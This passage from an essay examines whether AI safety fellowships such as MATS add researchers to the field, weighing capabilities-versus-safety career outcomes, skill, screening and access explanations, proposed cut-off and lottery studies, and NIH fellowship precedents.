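If 80% of alumni work in safety, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that 10% work in capabilities, five times Kidd's earlier figure. The later figure may be higher because it includes ordinary AI jobs at other companies, while the earlier one covered only frontier labs. Those jobs probably contribute less to the most powerful systems. More alumni may also have moved into capabilities since the earlier figure. People outside MATS can't check either explanation without the alumni's job titles.

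Even at a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, the program does much more good than harm if a safety researcher does as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm. It would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more harm than eight safety researchers did good, or if much of the work counted as safety did no good.

### When safety work may speed up AI development

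The strongest critics doubt that the work counted in the table's safety column makes AI safer. In the comments on Kidd's post about founders, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that expanding the field mostly means "shoveling talent into" frontier labs. He thought that researchers there come under pressure to understate the risks, and that their work has done little to make advanced AI safer. Another commenter asked why scarce charitable money should help extremely rich companies recruit.

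A related worry is that safety research can make an AI product better without making future systems safe. Habryka gave the example of a training environment that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia. Its makers might sell it as a way to reduce false statements, but Habryka would call it an ordinary improvement in capabilities. Another commenter disagreed about well-made safety training, arguing that if models rarely lied by accident, developers could investigate every lie as a possible sign of something worse. The commenter accepted that such work could also make companies look more competent than they are and prevent some early failures that would have served as warnings.

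Adam Scholl, now a researcher at Missing Measures, helped MIRI recruit at workshops on AI risk from 2018 to 2020. The participant Scholl most obviously influenced seemed uninterested at first, then decided to work on AI safety. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Scholl called this kind of backfire "paradoxical impact" and argued that it is hard to predict whether changing someone's career will do good, because the recruiter has little control over what that person does next.

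Kidd answered that few MATS alumni worked at OpenAI, but mistakenly said that 27% of alumni worked at frontier labs. Scholl wrote that this figure would be very alarming to someone in Kidd's position, but made clear that this was not a judgment of MATS overall. Kidd later corrected the mistake. The 27% was the share of alumni in AI safety who worked at for-profit companies of any kind, the same group that makes up the 22% of all alumni mentioned above.

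A lot depends on how one counts those people. If 80% of alumni work in safety and 10% in capabilities, moving the 22% from the first group to the second changes the ratio from 8 to 1 to less than 2 to 1:

(80 − 22) ÷ (10 + 22) = 1.8

This is harsher than most critics would be, because the 22% includes people at start-ups and people at a frontier lab that publishes their work for anyone to use. But it shows that better career data alone can't settle the dispute, since two people could agree on where every fellow works and still disagree about whether the program has reduced the risk.

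Kidd did not think Anthropic's safety research was worthless, and wanted more people doing such work at Anthropic and at Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Kidd thought it was bad for the world that AI companies were doubling or tripling each year, but that it would be worse if safety research failed to keep up. Kidd also accepted that some people would do counterproductive work as the field grew, and that some companies that now hire MATS alumni might later lose the field's trust, as OpenAI had.

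Some critics go further and blame the wider movement to recruit people to work on existential risk for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The fellowships covered here can't have contributed, because all three companies existed before MATS took its first fellows. Bergal also argued that so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons that new programs can speed up its development only slightly. This is a good reason to think one more capabilities researcher does less harm now than in 2018. It applies less to the rare fellow who becomes a leading researcher at a frontier lab, and selective fellowships look for people with that kind of ability.

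## Whether fellowships train researchers or screen them for employers

By MATS's count, about 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety or security. The program may have made them better researchers, shown employers how good they already were, or introduced them to people who hire and fund researchers. Some would have entered the field without it. Economists have debated a similar question about university degrees for decades, and their models help show what evidence would settle it for fellowships.

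### Skill, screening and access

Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) treats education as an investment. People give up time and wages to learn, and employers later pay them more because they can do more. If fellowships work this way, fellows learn to choose questions, design experiments and drop bad ideas, which makes them better researchers whether or not employers know they attended.

Michael Spence showed in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) that a qualification can raise pay without teaching anything. Employers can't see ability directly, but a qualification can reveal it if able people find it easier to get. It separates the two groups when:

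cost to an able person < gain in pay < cost to a less able person

Suppose people learn nothing by earning a qualification, but it raises their pay by $100,000. Earning it takes an able person $75,000 worth of time and effort, and a less able person $150,000 worth. Only able people will earn it, so employers are right to pay its holders more.

A fellowship doesn't fit Spence's model exactly, because people have to be admitted and can't complete one through effort alone. Later screening models, such as the one Joseph Stiglitz published in 1975, fit better, because in them an institution can test and sort people. MATS in effect tests people twice, at admission and then over three months of work with a mentor.

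Contacts and money may matter as much as skill or proof of skill. An able newcomer may know no one to work with and have no way to pay for a project. A fellowship provides a mentor, colleagues, an office and often help with grants. The founders of MATS thought a lack of these things was keeping capable people out of the field.

The three accounts make different predictions:

| | Skill | Screening | Access |
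|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able applicants who don't get in | Do weaker research until they learn the same skills elsewhere | Do equally good research once hired, but take longer to get hired | Do well if they already have contacts and money, and otherwise struggle |
| A four-week trial | Loses most of the benefit | Keeps much of it, if four weeks is long enough to judge someone | Keeps most of the contacts, but not the months of funding |
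| What fellows should value most | Teaching and practice | The name on their résumé and the mentor's reference | Introductions, peers and help with grants |
| What employers should value most | What a candidate can do, however they learned it | The selective admission and the mentor's frank opinion | A chance to meet candidates they would not have found |

All three accounts predict that equally able applicants who don't get in will do worse than fellows at first. If they do just as well, the program has mostly picked people who were going to succeed anyway.

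### What alumni say they gained

When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, they credited the program with more research or technical skill (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes connections and résumés as dominating this list, but skill comes first in its table, by a margin too small to mean much. The résumé and the reference both fit the screening account and have 51 mentions combined, but some people probably named both.

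The categories also overlap, because a fellow who learns to write a good paper gains both a skill and a line on a résumé. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". The response doesn't show whether the employer cared about the skills, the paper or both.

The 2024 survey also asked alumni who had got past a first interview how the program had helped. MATS reports that 49% said it had increased their skills, 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning evidence of ability that an employer can easily recognise, and 8% said it had not contributed. These percentages match 19, 15 and three people out of 39. Alumni can judge what they learned better than they can judge why an employer hired them.

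The evidence that fellows become more skilled comes mostly from their own ratings. No program appears to have published results from a research test given to the same fellows before and after the fellowship. A few alumni thought they had given up other training. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would probably have spent the time learning to program better.

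The evidence for access also comes mostly from surveys. In 2024, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the listed kinds of connection. Of the respondents, 82% called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of the program, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One wrote that they could not have made their connections without MATS, and that they would probably have been less committed to an AI safety career without those connections. Access can also lead to new organisations, as it did with Apollo.

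Few alumni have said publicly whether they would have been hired anyway. One expected to end up in technical research, which they thought would have been unlikely without MATS, but they weren't sure the change was for the better. Ryan Kidd has named Sara Price, now at Anthropic, as one of many alumni who got jobs because of the program. Kidd argues that the best applicants would take a full-time job at a safety organisation if they could get one, since MATS pays less and has less prestige. That suggests most fellows had no such offer when they started, though they might have had one six months later even without MATS.

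In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, calls this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. But people don't usually work unpaid unless they expect to gain something they can't easily get elsewhere. Many fellows were therefore determined, but they may not have been able to succeed alone.

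### Why screening can still help the field

The best evidence that fellowships screen researchers comes from employers. Some asked MATS Research for four-week trials, and they would be unlikely to give up two-thirds of the program if they thought its main benefit was training. But other interviewees said candidates needed more technical training and better research taste. This suggests that employers do value skill, though they may doubt that a fellowship teaches enough of it.

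Screening is useful when few people have time to supervise. Suppose an organisation can take on three new researchers, and half of the plausible candidates can work independently. If it can't tell them apart, it will hire 1.5 good researchers on average. If mentors' references raise the odds to 80%, it will hire 2.4:

3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

Screening can give the same supervisors more good researchers to work with, even if it makes no candidate more able. When a reader raised this benefit, Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is a real service to employers, even if a program never gets anyone a job they wouldn't otherwise have had. She suggested estimating its value by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

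Fellows also learn whether the field suits them. One respondent to the 2024 survey, who had a slightly negative experience, came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and wondered whether this was a useful realisation. Someone who finds out in three months that research doesn't suit them may avoid several years in the wrong job.

Screening also has drawbacks. If employers come to expect a fellowship, an able person who narrowly misses one will find it harder to get hired. A long program is also an expensive way to test people. At the stipend MATS will pay in January 2027, a 12-week program costs $19,200 per fellow in stipends alone, while a four-week program would cost $6,400. To justify the difference, the longer program needs to teach fellows something, produce useful research or judge people much more accurately.

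### Two programs that each place 80%

A placement rate can't show how much a program helped. Imagine two programs that each see 80% of their fellows go on to jobs in AI safety. Both also follow up their near-misses, the applicants who almost got in, and who in this example were just as able as the fellows:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in AI safety jobs | 80% | 80% |
| Near-misses in AI safety jobs | 75% | 40% |
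| Extra placements per 100 fellows | 5 | 40 |
| Cost per extra placement, at $30,000 per fellow | $600,000 | $75,000 |

The cost per fellow is PIBBSS's estimate for adding one person to its fellowship. Both programs could truthfully advertise the same 80%, but program B improves its fellows' chances eight times as much.

Program B's result still doesn't show how the program helps its fellows. They might have learned more, impressed employers with the program's name, or made useful contacts.

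The comparison can also exaggerate what the field gains. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for 120 jobs, and that without the program each group would have filled 60 of them. If the program does nothing except make employers prefer its fellows, the fellows might take 80 jobs and leave 40 for the others. The rates would be 80% and 40%, the same as at program B, but the field would still have 120 researchers.

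Thomas-Walters argues more generally that a placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Among the organisations she looked at, only 80,000 Hours had come close to addressing the second condition, by noting that in 15 of its placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

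Nobody has published even the simpler comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs that help people into AI safety, including MATS, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Astra, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published results for a comparison group. Two programs reported the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one reported its full cost per outcome. Christopher Clay, who compiled the alumni profiles from nine fellowships, called this comparison the "Golden Egg" and had no easy way to make it.

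Kidd replied to the audit that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never made the investigations public. Kidd also said MATS was working on a new impact analysis of its own.

### Studies that would decide it

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which would compare applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. If scores near the cut-off depend partly on luck, the two groups should be about equally able, and a jump in later success at the cut-off would measure the program's effect. She suggests checking who is working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Programs already have the scores, and much of the career information is public.

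Some evidence suggests that scores near a cut-off are noisy. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's earlier and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who eventually did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The design would be hard to apply at MATS, which has no single cut-off. Each mentor ranks the applicants to their own stream, so someone who just misses a place in a popular stream may be better than someone admitted to another. A fairer study would compare the last person admitted to a stream with the first person turned down from it, and repeat this across many streams.

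A similar study could follow the waiting list. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on its waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 75% of the second later worked in AI safety, the margin of error for the five-point difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 120 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 63) = 0.129, or about 13 points

The true difference could be anywhere from −8 to 18 points. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the range would be 26 to 54 points, so one cohort could reveal a large effect but not a small one. With ten cohorts of this size, the margin of error on the five-point difference would shrink to about four points.

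People on a waiting list also keep looking for mentors. Some may get a place later, and 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to that cohort had applied to MATS before. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow from autumn 2026 describes being rejected by Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of nine MATS streams. This person would be a near-miss in a study of Astra, despite receiving much the same help from MATS.

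This makes a program look less useful than having no fellowship at all would. Suppose a quarter of program B's near-misses later complete a fellowship just as good and then do as well as its own fellows. Their overall success rate of 40% would break down like this:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 27% = 40%

Only about 27% of those who never did a fellowship would have succeeded, so doing one would raise the success rate by 53 points compared with doing none. The 40-point figure is also useful because it measures what a place at program B adds when other programs exist.

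Near-miss comparisons also leave out the strongest fellows. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, said its courses are mainly for the best three participants in a group of about 15, who often have more impact than the rest combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems true of getting a first job, but less obviously true of founding an organisation with people they met in the program.

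The cleanest design is a lottery, in which a program draws lots for, say, 100 places among 200 applicants it considers good enough. Kidd opposed randomising a MATS cohort because mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to work with the best applicants, and even slightly weaker fellows could waste their time. Kidd also noted that the program's most important results typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, a long wait for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. These are reasonable objections to assigning fellows to mentors at random, but a mentor who can't choose between two applicants loses little by tossing a coin. Neither objection applies to looking up what past applicants went on to do.

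A lottery could also help distinguish between the three accounts. One reader suggested giving applicants who lost the draw a certificate showing they had been selected. If employers valued the certificate almost as much as the fellowship, much of the program's value would come from its admissions process. Any remaining difference in how employers treated the two groups would reflect what happened after admission, including the mentor's reference and the contacts fellows made.

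To isolate skill, the program could give both groups the same research task a year later and have experts grade it without knowing who had been a fellow, so that reputation and contacts would not affect the grades. If fellows did no better on the task but still found jobs faster, that would be strong evidence for screening or access. If people with few contacts beforehand gained the most, access would be the likelier explanation, though screening could also explain it if employers had found those people hardest to judge.

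Studies of small medical programs have made such comparisons. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* compares alumni of a fellowship that takes 10 to 15 people a year with applicants it interviewed but did not select. *Integrating clinical and research training in child psychiatry* (2020), by Calhoun, Bloch and colleagues, compares 30 trainees with 60 people who had ranked about as highly but trained elsewhere. Those 30 trainees came from 15 yearly cohorts, whereas MATS admits four times as many people in a single summer.

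### Two precedents from medicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives postdoctoral training grants to young scientists. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied all applications from 1980 to 2000. Using both an ordinary regression and a regression discontinuity analysis, they found that a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Many unsuccessful applicants could presumably find another postdoctoral post, so the extra paper probably measures the benefit of this grant compared with other training, rather than with no training.

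*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. Better research could explain this, but so could the prestige of an earlier award. Jacob and Lefgren's result is somewhat better evidence of training, because a scientist has to do the work to publish a paper. But a grant can also lead to more papers just by paying for research time.

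Another study of the same fellowships, *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, warns that regression discontinuity doesn't suit many funding schemes. NIH staff and institute leaders had some discretion over awards, so reviewers' scores did not fully determine who got the money. If staff pick the more promising of the low scorers, applicants just above and below the cut-off no longer differ only by luck. Mentors at MATS have even more discretion, so the warning applies there too.

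The other precedent is closer to a mentored fellowship. From 1953 the NIH brought young doctors to its campus, usually for two or three years, to do research under its scientists. During the Vietnam War this counted as military service. The share of eligible graduates who applied rose from about 20% in 1963 to perhaps 80% in 1971, and many applicants had no particular plans to do research.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2020), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. Selection was partly arbitrary. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his background in literature had helped him get in more than any interest in his interviewer's field, because the interviewer's wife was a poet who wished her husband's colleagues talked about books.

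But those who attended also had stronger records on average, so the researchers estimated each man's chance of selection from his medical school, publications, degrees and honours, and weighted the data accordingly:

Weight = 1 ÷ (estimated chance of the outcome that actually occurred)

A man with an 80% chance of selection who attended counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 people, and one with the same chance who did not attend counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. This makes the two groups similar on everything in the records:

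| | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
| Career publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | 68% more |
| Reached the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 77% higher odds |

The elite here are winners of a Nobel Prize or one of several other major honours. Weighting cut the apparent effect on measures of research output by 25% to 50%. A fellowship that compared its alumni with the applicants it rejected could exaggerate its effect by a similar amount or more. The estimates may still be too high, because weighting can't correct for anything interviewers noticed that nobody wrote down.

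The results also give some evidence that the program trained researchers. Many of the men who did not attend received research training elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the difference between the groups seems to come from where and how they trained. Azoulay and colleagues also found that attendees kept a distinctive style of research that connected laboratory work with patients' illnesses. This suggests training, because a prestigious name helps someone get a job but doesn't obviously change how they do research. Contacts might change it, though, and NIH scientists may have chosen young doctors who already preferred this style.

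A 12-week AI safety fellowship should probably have a much smaller effect. Even with a 12-month extension, a MATS fellow gets only about 15 months. The typical NIH applicant had published nothing, while MATS looks for people who have already done research. The military draft also brought in doctors who would otherwise have gone into ordinary practice. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute for decades, thought he would have ended up in private practice in New York without the program. Most MATS fellows already wanted to work on AI safety, so the fellowship has less room to change their plans. PIBBSS may be closer to the NIH program in this respect, since it recruits scientists who might otherwise have stayed in their own fields.
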